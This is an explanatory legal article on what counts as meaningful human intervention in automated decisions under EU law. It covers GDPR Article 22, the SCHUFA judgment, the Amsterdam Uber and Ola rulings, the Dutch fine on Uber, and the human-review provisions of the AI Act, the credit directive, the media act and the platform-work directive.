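# Meaningful human intervention in EU law and the risk of conflicting interpretations

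## What the phrase means and which EU laws use it

In European Union law, meaningful human intervention is the involvement of a person who has the practical ability, not just the formal authority, to change the outcome of a decision that a computer system has made or prepared. Several EU laws require a person's involvement in decisions about credit, work or online speech. They don't share a definition of it, and they use different terms, including human intervention, human oversight and human review.

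Suppose a woman applies for a loan on a bank's website, a scoring system rates her application, and the bank refuses it automatically, with no person involved. Now suppose the bank has an employee review such refusals before they are sent. If the employee receives two hundred every morning and confirms them all with one click, this is hardly a human decision. If the employee opens her file, notices that the system missed a second income and has the authority to grant the loan, most people would say that the employee decided. The hard cases lie in between, such as an employee who reads each file with care but follows the score almost every time, or one who may only refer doubtful files to a superior. What such an employee would have to do for the refusal to count as a human decision depends on which law requires human involvement, and why.

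### Regulations, directives, the Court and guidance

The EU legislates mainly through regulations and directives. A regulation generally binds people, companies and authorities in every member state directly. A directive sets a result that member states must achieve but lets them choose the means, a distinction the Library of Congress draws in *European Union* (2023) when introducing the new consumer credit rules. National parliaments must therefore turn a directive into national law by a set date. Until they do, a courier or a borrower generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company.

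Directives also vary in how far they let national laws differ. The Consumer Credit Directive, in the final text from the Council of the EU (2023), forbids national rules that diverge from its harmonised provisions, apart from listed exceptions. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, sets minimum protections for platform workers that member states may exceed. A courier's right to have a person review a decision may therefore be stronger in one member state than in another, even when both comply with the directive.

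The Court of Justice makes the final decision on what EU law means. Typically, a national court pauses a case and asks the Court how to interpret a provision. The national court then applies the Court's answer to the case, and courts in the other member states follow the same interpretation. In *SCHUFA* (2023), which began with such a request, the Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

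Most questions never reach that stage, and companies cannot wait for those that do. Supervisors and the European Commission, the EU's executive, therefore publish guidelines on how they read the law. These guidelines do not bind courts, but they matter to companies because they show what the authority that can fine them will look for. For example, the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), directs the Commission to write guidelines on the articles that include human oversight. Member states must take the Commission's guidelines into account when they implement penalties.

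### From a "sole basis" to human intervention

France legislated on the matter as early as 1978, with Law no. 78-17 of 6 January. The law also created the country's data protection authority, as CNIL's *1er rapport annuel 1978-1980* (1980) records. Under Article 2, in the definitive text in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), no court decision that involves judging human behaviour may rest on automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality. Administrative and private decisions, such as those of a ministry or a bank, may use such processing, but not as their sole basis. Article 3 added a right to know and contest the information and the reasoning used in automated processing whose results are held against you.

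None of this involves a human reviewer. The legislature prohibited relying on a single basis but did not specify what else was required, so a second document might have been enough.

Article 15 of Directive 95/46/EC, the EU's 1995 data protection law, gave people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluates them, for example their creditworthiness. It allowed exceptions, notably for contracts. The directive mentioned arrangements for people to put their point of view as a possible safeguard, but it did not require anyone in particular to reconsider the decision.

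The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced that directive in 2018. Its Article 22, headed *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect a person in a similarly significant way. It allows such decisions only where a contract requires them, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) must offer at least human intervention, a chance to express a view and a way to contest the decision. Article 22 therefore now refers to human involvement twice, implicitly in the word "solely" and explicitly among the safeguards. The GDPR's preamble also uses the example of the refused loan, citing the automatic refusal of an online credit application without any human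 intervention.

The Law Enforcement Directive, adopted in the same year as the GDPR, covers the police and criminal justice. Its Article 11 contains the same phrase about human intervention on the part of the controller, but it requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions unless a law authorises them. The GDPR is less direct, granting a "right not to be subject" to such decisions. In *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) examined whether this is a prohibition or a right that the person must exercise. Under the second reading, a company could automate decisions freely until somebody objected. In *SCHUFA*, the Court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle.

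The standard that human oversight must be "meaningful" comes from guidance, not from Article 22 of the GDPR, which doesn't contain the word. The GDPR uses it elsewhere, for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that controllers must give people, but never as a standard for the human reviewer. The Article 29 Working Party, the body of national data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), set the standard in its guidelines on automated decisions, revised in February 2018. The guidelines say that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The EDPB, in which the authorities now agree common guidance, later endorsed the guidelines.

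Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, tells the public that processing is automated where it happens "without human intervention". Taken literally, this would mean that one human click each morning is enough to stop processing from counting as automated. De Cooman, a legal scholar writing on *SCHUFA*, identifies four controversies over Article 22, one of which is whether human control must be effective or can be merely nominal. The supervisory authorities' answer is that the intervention must be "meaningful". This is sensible, but their guidance does not bind the courts.

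### The wording of six laws

Since the GDPR, the EU has put a person into at least five more laws, each time in different words.

| Law | Exact words | Article | Applies from | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Regulation 2016/679 | "based solely on automated processing"; "the right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller" | 22(1); 22(3) | 25 May 2018 | National data protection authorities |
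| AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689 | "effectively overseen by natural persons"; "assign human oversight to natural persons" | 14(1); 26(2) | 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I | National market surveillance authorities; the Commission's AI Office for some systems |
| Digital Services Act, Regulation 2022/2065 | "appropriately qualified staff, and not solely on the basis of automated means" | 20(6) | 17 February 2024; earlier for very large platforms | The Commission for very large platforms; national Digital Services Coordinators for others |
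| Consumer Credit Directive, 2023/2225 | "the right to request and obtain from the creditor human intervention"; "right to human assessment" | 18(8); 18(9) | 20 November 2026, through national law | Authorities designated by each member state |
| European Media Freedom Act, Regulation 2024/1083 | "human review or editorial control" | 18(1) | 8 August 2025 | National media regulators, which meet in the European Board for Media Services |
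| Platform Work Directive, 2024/2831 | "shall be taken by a human being"; "Human review" | 10(5); heading of 11 | National law due by 2 December 2026 | Data protection authorities on data protection matters; other national authorities for the rest |

Member states had to adopt their new consumer credit laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023). At the start of December 2026, the borrower's right to human intervention had therefore applied for only about two weeks. The deadline for the platform work rules was 2 December 2026.

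By contrast, the amending regulation postponed the AI Act's duties for the uses in Annex III, a list of sensitive fields, by sixteen months. It entered into force six days before those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The legislature cited delays in technical standards and national supervisory structures. Credit assessment is among the postponed uses (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

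Another provision of the amended act may matter more to the loan applicant. High-risk systems already in service on the new date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank that installs a scoring system in 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore be exempt from the oversight duty for as long as it uses the system.

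The application dates for the other two regulations are settled. The Digital Services Act has applied to all the online platforms and other intermediaries it governs since 17 February 2024, according to European Sources Online. EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1083* (2024) also gives a later date for the media law, 8 May 2027, but that date does not concern Article 18.

The authorities in the table's last column vary because the EU assigns each requirement to whichever authority already supervises the sector. The Commission is the primary regulator of platforms with at least 45 million users, according to Kurzy.cz's *Digital Services Act (Questions and Answers)*, and the member state of establishment supervises the rest. For consumer credit, each member state may choose a financial supervisor or another body that must cooperate with one. The Platform Work Directive makes data protection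 authorities responsible for the data protection side of its human oversight rules, and these authorities also interpret Article 22.

### Five jobs for a person

The wordings differ partly because different people drafted them and partly because the person intervening has different jobs to do. Five of these jobs are worth distinguishing.

Under Article 22(1) of the GDPR, a person's involvement determines whether the ban on solely automated decisions applies. If the bank's employee really decides, the refusal is not solely automated, and the bank needs none of the three exceptions. This gives companies a reason to point to human involvement in the process. The Platform Work Directive has a similar but stricter rule. A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, even if the worker consents to automation.

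Some laws provide human intervention as **a remedy**, which means that a person steps in after the decision because someone has asked. The GDPR provides this for the automated decisions it permits. Consumer credit law goes further and covers any creditworthiness assessment that "involves the use of" automated processing of personal data. The woman with the refused loan can ask for an explanation, state her case and request a review even if an employee made the original decision with the score on the screen. Platform workers have a comparable right against decisions that an automated system took or supported, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

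**A design duty.** Human oversight in the AI Act applies to a system in use, whether or not anyone has complained about a particular result. The provider, which develops or markets the system, must build it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, which uses it, must appoint people fit to do so. Directive 2024/2831 on platform work imposes a related duty. It requires platforms to evaluate at least every two years how individual automated decisions affect workers, and to employ overseers with the competence, training and authority to override those decisions. It also protects overseers from dismissal for doing their job, which suggests that the drafters had considered why an employee might hesitate to disagree with the system.

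**Complaint handling.** Under the Digital Services Act, a social network may let software remove a post, but if the user complains, the platform must involve qualified staff and may not settle the complaint by automated means alone. This resembles the GDPR remedy, except that the user does not have to show that the removal had a legal or similarly significant effect.

In media law, the human's role is to take editorial responsibility for what a news organisation publishes, not to reconsider a decision about a person. A news organisation that wants special treatment from very large platforms must declare, among other things, that it publishes no AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. In return, the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum*, a platform must give reasons and normally allow 24 hours for a reply before it suspends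 the organisation's content or restricts its visibility under the platform's own terms. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Commission guidelines extend this protection to AI-generated material, subject to the same condition of human review or editorial control.

An employee can do one of these jobs well without doing another. Suppose the bank appoints a trained analyst who studies the scoring system every month and can switch it off. That is a serious attempt at oversight in the AI Act's sense, but the analyst never saw the woman's application, and for the purposes of Article 22 nobody took part in refusing it. When the EU amended the AI Act in 2026, the legislature warned in the preamble against "inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement" where AI rules meet sectoral and national law.

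## When human involvement takes a decision outside the GDPR ban

Article 22 of the GDPR does not ban refusals made by an employee, so courts have had to ask what the employee actually did.

### Three conditions

The test comes from the Court of Justice (CJEU) in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), also known as the *SCHUFA* judgment. Article 22(1) applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company is therefore outside the ban if any one of these conditions is not met.

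The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court reads the word broadly, partly because the preamble says that a decision "may include a measure". A formal letter of refusal is a decision, but a block on an account or, as in SCHUFA, a credit score may also be one.

A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual position. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the cancellation of a contract and the refusal of a social benefit as examples. The phrase "similarly significant" is vaguer. Besides the refused online loan, the preamble mentions internet recruitment without any human intervention. Most targeted advertising does not have such an effect. The sums involved can be small. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes case C-203/22, in which an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth EUR 10 a month because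 she had failed an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good. The Court's February 2025 judgment dealt with the explanation such a customer can demand, so it sets no minimum amount.

Human involvement mainly affects the remaining condition, that the decision be based "solely" on automated processing. The person has to take part in the individual decision. An engineer who wrote the scoring software, or a manager who chose the cut-off score two years earlier, has taken no part in refusing a particular applicant. The wording does not specify how much a person must contribute before a decision stops being solely automated.

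Human involvement can also affect a person's right to an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in 2023 that this right covers only decisions within Article 22. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), criticised that reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes. In 2020, the Austrian data protection authority had already granted a request for this information about a decision that was not fully automated. National courts remain divided, according to Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*. In a country that follows the Amsterdam ruling, a bank that adds an employee to the process may avoid both the ban and the duty to explain the score under Article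 15(1)(h).

### Why it is a prohibition

Before *SCHUFA*, the Article 29 Working Party and most scholars read Article 22(1) as a ban that applied whether or not anyone objected. A minority, including Thouvenin and colleagues, read it as a right that a person must invoke.

In *SCHUFA* the Court agreed with the majority. It held that Article 22(1) "lays down a prohibition in principle" and that a person does not need to invoke a breach individually. The Court offered little argument for this beyond a reference to its Advocate General, who advises it before judgment, but its next paragraph gives a better one. Read together with the preamble, Article 22(2) authorises solely automated decisions only under its three exceptions. Listing these exceptions would make little sense if all other solely automated decisions were also permitted until somebody complained.

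In practice, if people had to object, they would first have to find out that a computer had made the decision. Mike points out that this burden would fall most heavily on those least able to handle it.

The Court's reading allows a supervisor to act against a company without waiting for each affected person to object. It also requires the company to justify itself, because under the GDPR's accountability principle, which the Court recalled in the same judgment, a controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the rules on lawful processing. A bank that says "our employee decides" should therefore expect to have to prove what the employee does. In the Uber litigation, the company's failure to do so was decisive.

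The prohibition is not politically secure. Rijo reports that the European Commission later tried to change this reading. The United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, replaced its Article 22 on 5 February 2026. British law now permits significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, unless they involve especially sensitive data such as health data.

### What the 2018 guidelines ask of the reviewer

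The Working Party's guidelines (WP251rev.01) remain the fullest official account of what "solely" means in Article 22. Under them, a controller cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

The guidelines require the reviewer to have both the authority and the competence to change the decision. A call-centre worker may understand that the system has misread an applicant's income but lack the authority to do more than pass the file upwards. A branch director with full power to grant the loan may not know what the score measures, and so lack the competence. Under the guidelines, neither reviewer's involvement takes the refusal outside the ban.

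The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. Whether she can do so depends on the design of her screen as much as on her diligence. If the bank shows its employee only a name, a score and a button, she cannot notice an applicant's second income.

According to the Working Party, a decision is not based solely on automated processing when, for example, a system produces what is in effect a recommendation and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account before making the final decision. Under the guidelines, controllers should also record how far people are involved, and at what stage, in the data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks that the GDPR requires for some kinds of processing.

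The guidelines' phrase "actual influence on the result" is ambiguous. It could mean that the reviewer examines each case and is free to depart from the system's output, or that the reviewer's involvement changes at least some results. The guidelines do not set a rate of disagreement that a bank must reach. If an employee reads every file and almost always agrees with the score, whether the decisions fall outside the ban may depend on which meaning applies.

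### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that gives businesses information about people's creditworthiness. It calculates a score, the probability that a person will behave in a certain way, such as repaying a loan. It assigns the person to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that its members will behave alike.

A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the Court calls OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only informed its business partners, who made the actual decisions.

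OQ complained in October 2018 to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it had arrived at the score, because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain it, because it did not know. In October 2021 the Wiesbaden court therefore asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score is itself a solely automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

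The Court answered yes on 7 December 2023, taking the three conditions in turn. It held that the concept of a decision is wide enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. It found the second condition met because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's activity was profiling, which the GDPR defines as a form of automated processing, and because the referring court had described the score as automated in its question.

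The Court considered the lender's role only under the third condition. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". The score therefore affected the applicant at least significantly. Because the score played "a determining role" in the granting of credit, the Court classified producing it as a decision in itself.

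The Court supported this result by citing the purpose of Article 22. Because three parties were involved, treating the score as mere preparation would risk circumvention of the article and leave OQ in the gap that the Wiesbaden court had described.

This is an unusual way to deal with human involvement. Under "solely", the Court asked only whether SCHUFA's calculation was automated, which it plainly was. It then used the bank's dependence on the score to show that the calculation had serious effects. The Court therefore never had to examine whether anybody at the bank had exercised judgement, although one might have expected it to ask that under "solely".

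The phrase "draws strongly" came from the Wiesbaden court, and the Court of Justice did not define it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders behave. If another court found that a bank treated the same score as one of six considerations and often lent to people with poor scores, the score would probably not be a decision when that bank used it. An agency could therefore fall under Article 22 for one client but not for another, even though it performs the same calculation for both and may not know how either uses the result.

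Where Article 22 does apply, the agency needs an exception of its own. The Wiesbaden court saw only one candidate, Paragraph 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, and had serious doubts about it because it regulates the use of scores and not their production. The Court of Justice left Wiesbaden to decide whether the provision was compatible with EU law, and warned that SCHUFA would be breaching the prohibition if it was not.

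SCHUFA's reliance on trade secrecy also looks weaker since the case about the EUR 10 phone contract. The Court ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. Rijo reports that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must submit that claim to the competent authority or court rather than simply refuse. An Austrian court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

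### The employee who nearly always follows the score

*SCHUFA* settles when an agency's score is a decision, but not whether the bank's own refusal is a human decision if an employee reads each file and follows the score in almost every case. The Court came closest to this question when it considered what would happen "even assuming" that the lender's act also fell under Article 22, but it went no further.

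There is a good argument that her refusals are still automated. If a poor score almost always leads to refusal, the score determines the outcome and she only signs off on it. The Court's concern about circumvention applies here too, because otherwise any bank could avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve its automated refusals. Mike similarly concludes from *SCHUFA* and national decisions that intermediate outputs can count as automated decisions where they materially shape what follows, and that human review fails if reviewers rubber-stamp the output without criteria for interpreting it or authority to depart from it. It is also unclear why the origin of the score should matter. If an agency's score is a decision because the bank follows it, the same ought to be true of a score that the bank calculates in-house and follows as closely.

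On the opposing view, the employee who reviews the score makes the decision. The Court tied its reasoning to a situation with three parties and a gap between them. There is no such gap when a bank calculates its own score, since it knows the logic and answers for the refusal. The Court also classified the production of the score, which is a different act from the refusal. A competent reviewer working with a good score would be expected to agree with it often. If the system proposes to refuse a hundred applications and ninety-seven are hopeless, an employee who studies them all and approves the other three has followed the score 97% of the time. So has a colleague who confirms ninety-seven unread and approves three at random to look independent. The guidelines would treat these two reviewers very differently, even though their agreement rates are the same.

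The second view seems stronger about the employee herself, but it protects banks less than it appears to. The rate of agreement is not decisive, but it is evidence that the bank must explain. An employee who confirms two hundred refusals in a four-hour morning has an average of seventy-two seconds for each. A high rate of agreement may not count against the bank if it can produce her notes, the files she reopened and the cases in which she lent against the score, but if it can produce only the rate, a supervisory authority may reasonably conclude that she had no influence.

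Both views may also be right, but about different acts. The agency may have made an automated decision by producing the score, while the bank's employee made a human one by refusing the loan. That would be awkward, because the applicant's right under Article 22(3) to have a person intervene would apply against the agency, which can correct a score but cannot grant a loan.

### The Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola

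The Dutch courts had to decide directly whether human review took a decision outside the GDPR ban. A group of London drivers, supported by the App Drivers & Couriers Union, brought three cases against Uber and Ola, a competing ride-hailing company. One case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently deactivated for alleged fraud.

Uber argued that people had made the decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts. It said that its software looked for signs of fraud and that a specialist team then investigated the facts, following internal protocols and using its own knowledge and experience. Two team members had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that this was "meaningful human intervention", as the Dutch lawyer van Helden recounts. van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) note that the drivers had not contested Uber's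 account of its procedure, so the court had no reason to question it.

On appeal, the court considered what had happened in practice as well as how Uber described its process. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a Serbian law firm's account of the case, the protocols had the software apply dozens of rules, and the two employees then had to analyse other facts and circumstances before confirming or ruling out fraud. On paper, this was close to what the Working Party had recommended. But on 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal found that Uber had not explained how these employees influenced the decisions on three of the four drivers. It saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three or let them give their side.

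WageIndicator's *April 2023* summarizes an Uber ruling from the same day. Uber said that a risk team in Kraków had investigated each case manually, but it did not show that this amounted to much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had contacted after a first warning and a temporary block, before deciding their cases based on a conversation.

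The fourth driver lost because the court found actual human intervention sufficiently plausible. Uber said it had held a personal interview with this driver before the deactivation, and nobody disputed this.

BDK Advokati concludes that people must have a real opportunity to express their view before the company decides, which goes further than the ruling requires. The GDPR treats a hearing as a safeguard for automated decisions that an exception permits, but Article 22(1) does not make it part of the definition of a human decision. A reviewer could overturn a fraud flag by studying trip records without speaking to the driver, or could interview the driver without having the power to change the decision. In Amsterdam the interview served as evidence because it was the only thing Uber could show that a person, rather than software, had done.

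The Court of Appeal ruled eight months before *SCHUFA*, so it could not apply the "draws strongly" test. It asked whether Uber could show that the Kraków team had done something that mattered, not how often the team agreed with the software. Under this approach, the result for a bank employee who nearly always follows the score would depend on the record of her work. A similar procedure might pass at one company and fail at another, depending on the records each had kept.

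In the other two cases, the drivers wanted to know how the systems worked. They asked Uber how it matched passengers to drivers and set fares, and they asked Ola about its "fraud probability score", its earnings profile and its allocation of rides. The court granted most of the requests. According to WageIndicator's summary of the Ola ruling, the company had wrongly refused and had to give drivers information complete enough to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it. Metikoš adds that the companies had to disclose the factors considered and their relative weight at an aggregate level. The court confined this right to information to Article 22 decisions, so granting it meant treating several of the systems as solely automated and significant in their effects. In October 2023 the court ruled that Uber had failed to comply and owed EUR 584,000 in penalty payments, according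 to Eurofound, the EU's research agency on working conditions.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber EUR 824,990,000 for unlawful automated decisions about drivers and for failing to inform them sufficiently. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, submitted to the French authority, the CNIL. The Dutch authority took the lead because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The case covers events from 2018 to 2022, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

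The fine concerned Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts. Its systems temporarily blocked accounts for suspected fraud or customer ratings that were too low, and persistently low ratings led to permanent removal. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The effects were significant because blocked drivers could not take rides or earn money through the app.

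Human involvement was easier to assess in this case than in the Amsterdam one, because the authority found that there was no reviewer and so did not have to judge whether one had done enough. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." Taken alone, that would be a lower standard than the guidelines set, since a person can look at a decision without being able to change it. A company would be unwise to rely on a press statement for the standard.

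The Dutch authority treated the temporary block as an automated decision in its own right. This may affect the many companies that let software act at once and have staff examine the file later, which is understandable when fraud may be under way. On the authority's view, a careful review days later does not add human involvement to the earlier decision that stopped a driver's income. The company would need either an exception to the ban for that first step or a person to make the initial decision.

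Uber's published objections are mainly about the size of the fine. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports Uber as saying that 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021, and that it no longer deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. The figure of 126 covers only low ratings in one year. It excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, for which the authority has published no total either. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that the penalty is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of about EUR 44.5 billion. The authority's published summary does not divide the fine between the automated decisions and the failure to inform drivers, so it does not show how much of it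 was for the lack of human involvement.

A collective action in the Netherlands would apply Article 22 to more than deactivations. The Dutch foundation WIE International alleges in its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* (an extract from the summons) that Uber also breaches the ban when its system decides which driver is offered a ride and what the driver earns from it. The foundation is suing for people who have driven for Uber since 1 December 2020 in seven countries, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Its economic consultants estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch data set came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of EUR 7,508 a year. These figures are preliminary, and no court has tested them or the foundation's allegations.

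If people take no part in allocating rides, as the foundation says, the dispute will move from "solely" to the other two conditions. Giving one ride to another driver is hardly a decision with significant effects. Mike would leave such a "transactional non-selection" outside Article 22, but include flagging or downranking that changes a driver's standing and future access to work. He also argues that a series of automated steps can meet the threshold when their combined effect on a person's livelihood is large enough. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's 2023 rulings give the foundation some support, although they concerned what Uber had to disclose, not whether it could lawfully run the system. If the foundation's argument succeeds, Uber could hardly fix the breach by adding reviewers, since nobody can usefully reconsider each ride in the seconds before a driver accepts it. Uber would have to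 rely on one of the exceptions.

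## The right to have a person reconsider an automated decision

Under an exception to the GDPR's ban, a company may let software decide alone. A person then gets involved only afterwards, and only if somebody asks.

### What the exceptions require

When a controller automates a decision because this is necessary for a contract or because the person has explicitly consented, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives that person the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A bank cannot remove these rights in its loan terms. Whatever the basis for automating it, the decision may not rest on sensitive data, such as health data, without explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

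For decisions authorised by law, Article 22(2)(b) requires only that the law lay down "suitable measures", and does not mention human review. Read literally, it would let a parliament authorise automated tax assessments and provide for regular audits of the software instead of a human reviewer. The Court of Justice closed most of this gap in *SCHUFA*. Relying on the GDPR's preamble, it told the Wiesbaden court that suitable measures must include at least the same three rights, among them human intervention. The Court gave this as guidance on a German provision, not in answer to the question it had been asked, but a government would find it hard to argue that its citizens need no human reviewer.

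The practical difference is that national legislatures can design the procedure for the decisions they authorise. Some have been more precise than the GDPR.

### From the request to the answer

If the bank relies on the contract exception, the woman whose loan application its system refused overnight can ask for a person to reconsider, but she has to know that she has this right. When the bank collects her data, it must tell her that it uses automated decisions and what they could mean for her. However, the GDPR's list of rights that a company must mention at that point leaves out the right to human intervention, and Article 22 does not require the refusal letter to mention it either.

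The 2018 guidelines recommend that the message delivering the decision include a link to an appeals process, with a named contact and agreed timescales. Germany requires something similar for some health insurance claims. Under section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act, an insurer may automatically apply binding fee scales for medical treatment. If it doesn't grant a claim in full, it must tell the customer about the three rights by the time it announces the result.

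The applicant can make her request in any form and without giving reasons, and the bank normally may not charge her for it. However, the GDPR does not suspend the decision while she waits. This may matter little to an applicant who never had the loan, but a driver whose account is blocked may earn nothing through the app until somebody replies.

The bank then chooses the reviewer. Article 22(3) refers to intervention "on the part of the controller", so the bank can use its own staff, and the reviewer need not be independent of the team that runs the scoring system. Even the manager who set the cut-off score could review the resulting refusals. The guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and capability to change the decision, much as they do for an employee whose involvement takes a decision outside the ban, but they do not require the reviewer to have had no part in the original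 decision. An internal reviewer can have an advantage, since a branch manager who could grant a loan would be more use to the applicant than an outside ombudsman who could only recommend one. But an employee may find it awkward to overrule a model that her superiors chose, and the GDPR does not protect her if she does so often.

The reviewer's duties are less certain. If human intervention means checking that the system worked properly, the refusal may stand, because the system calculated the correct score from the data it had, which didn't include the applicant's second income. If intervention means making a new decision, the reviewer can consider that income and grant the loan. The guidelines support the second reading, since they call for a thorough assessment of all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. The wording of Article 22(3) also supports it, because a right to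 express a point of view would have little purpose if the reviewer could look only at the old data.

If the reviewer types the second income into the system and adopts whatever score comes out, the new decision may be as automated as the old one, and the applicant could ask for human intervention again. In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council examined a law that lets public authorities take some individual decisions by algorithm alone. It held that an authority may not rely exclusively on the algorithm when it answers an administrative appeal against such a decision. The same principle would make sense for a bank, although no provision of the GDPR states it.

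Article 22 does not set a deadline for answering a request for human review. Article 12(3), which covers requests under Articles 15 to 22, gives the controller one month to inform the person of the action it has taken, and allows two more months where requests are complex or numerous. A bank might argue that it meets this deadline by reporting that a review has begun. The United Kingdom's Data Protection Act 2018, as originally enacted, removed that doubt for decisions authorised by law by requiring the controller to consider the request, comply with it and inform the person in writing of the outcome, all within the same period.

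Article 22(3) also does not require the reviewer to give reasons for a second refusal. The preamble mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment", but the legislature left this out of the article, and it is unclear whether "such assessment" means the software's or the reviewer's. The Court's 2025 judgment on the EUR 10 phone contract partly helps the applicant. She can demand an explanation of the automated decision under Article 15(1)(h), which the Court linked to Article 22(3) because people need to understand a decision to contest it. That explanation covers how the system reached its result, but not why the reviewer agreed with it. Oddly, if the bank takes no action on her request, Article 12(4) requires it to tell her why and that she can complain to the supervisory authority or go to court.

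### Stronger rights for platform workers

The Platform Work Directive fills most of these gaps for couriers, drivers and others who find work through apps. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts the number of these workers in the EU at about 43 million and notes that platforms have spread from food delivery and ride-hailing to cleaning, care work and translation. The directive's rules on automated systems also protect people who are genuinely self-employed.

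Under Article 10(5), a human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account, and any other equally detrimental decision. The article has no exceptions for contract, consent or national law. A platform that wants to suspend an account within seconds of a fraud alert therefore needs somebody on duty to decide.

Article 10(5) does not specify how much that person must contribute. The provision would achieve almost nothing if one-click approval were enough, but national courts will have to work out the standard, probably using the GDPR guidelines and the Amsterdam rulings.

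Article 11 gives workers rights over a wider range of decisions, including many that may remain automated. A worker can obtain an oral or written explanation of any decision that an automated decision-making system took or supported. The platform must also name a contact person who has the competence, training and authority to discuss the facts and reasons behind the decision with the worker. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account, refusing to pay for completed work or changing someone's contractual status, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.

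The worker, or a representative where national law allows it, can then request a review. Within two weeks the platform must send a written reply that is precise and properly substantiated. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or offer adequate compensation where correction is no longer possible. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions in future, which may mean changing the system or ceasing to use it. Article 22(3) of the GDPR contains nothing like this last duty, so a bank could correct the refusal of every applicant who complains and leave the faulty model running for everyone else. (Other parts of the GDPR, such as the principle of accuracy, might still oblige it to act.)

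Article 11 covers decisions "supported" by automated systems, so a platform could not rely on the defence Uber used in Amsterdam, that people had made the final decision. A driver could demand an explanation and a review even if two specialists had studied the file for an hour.

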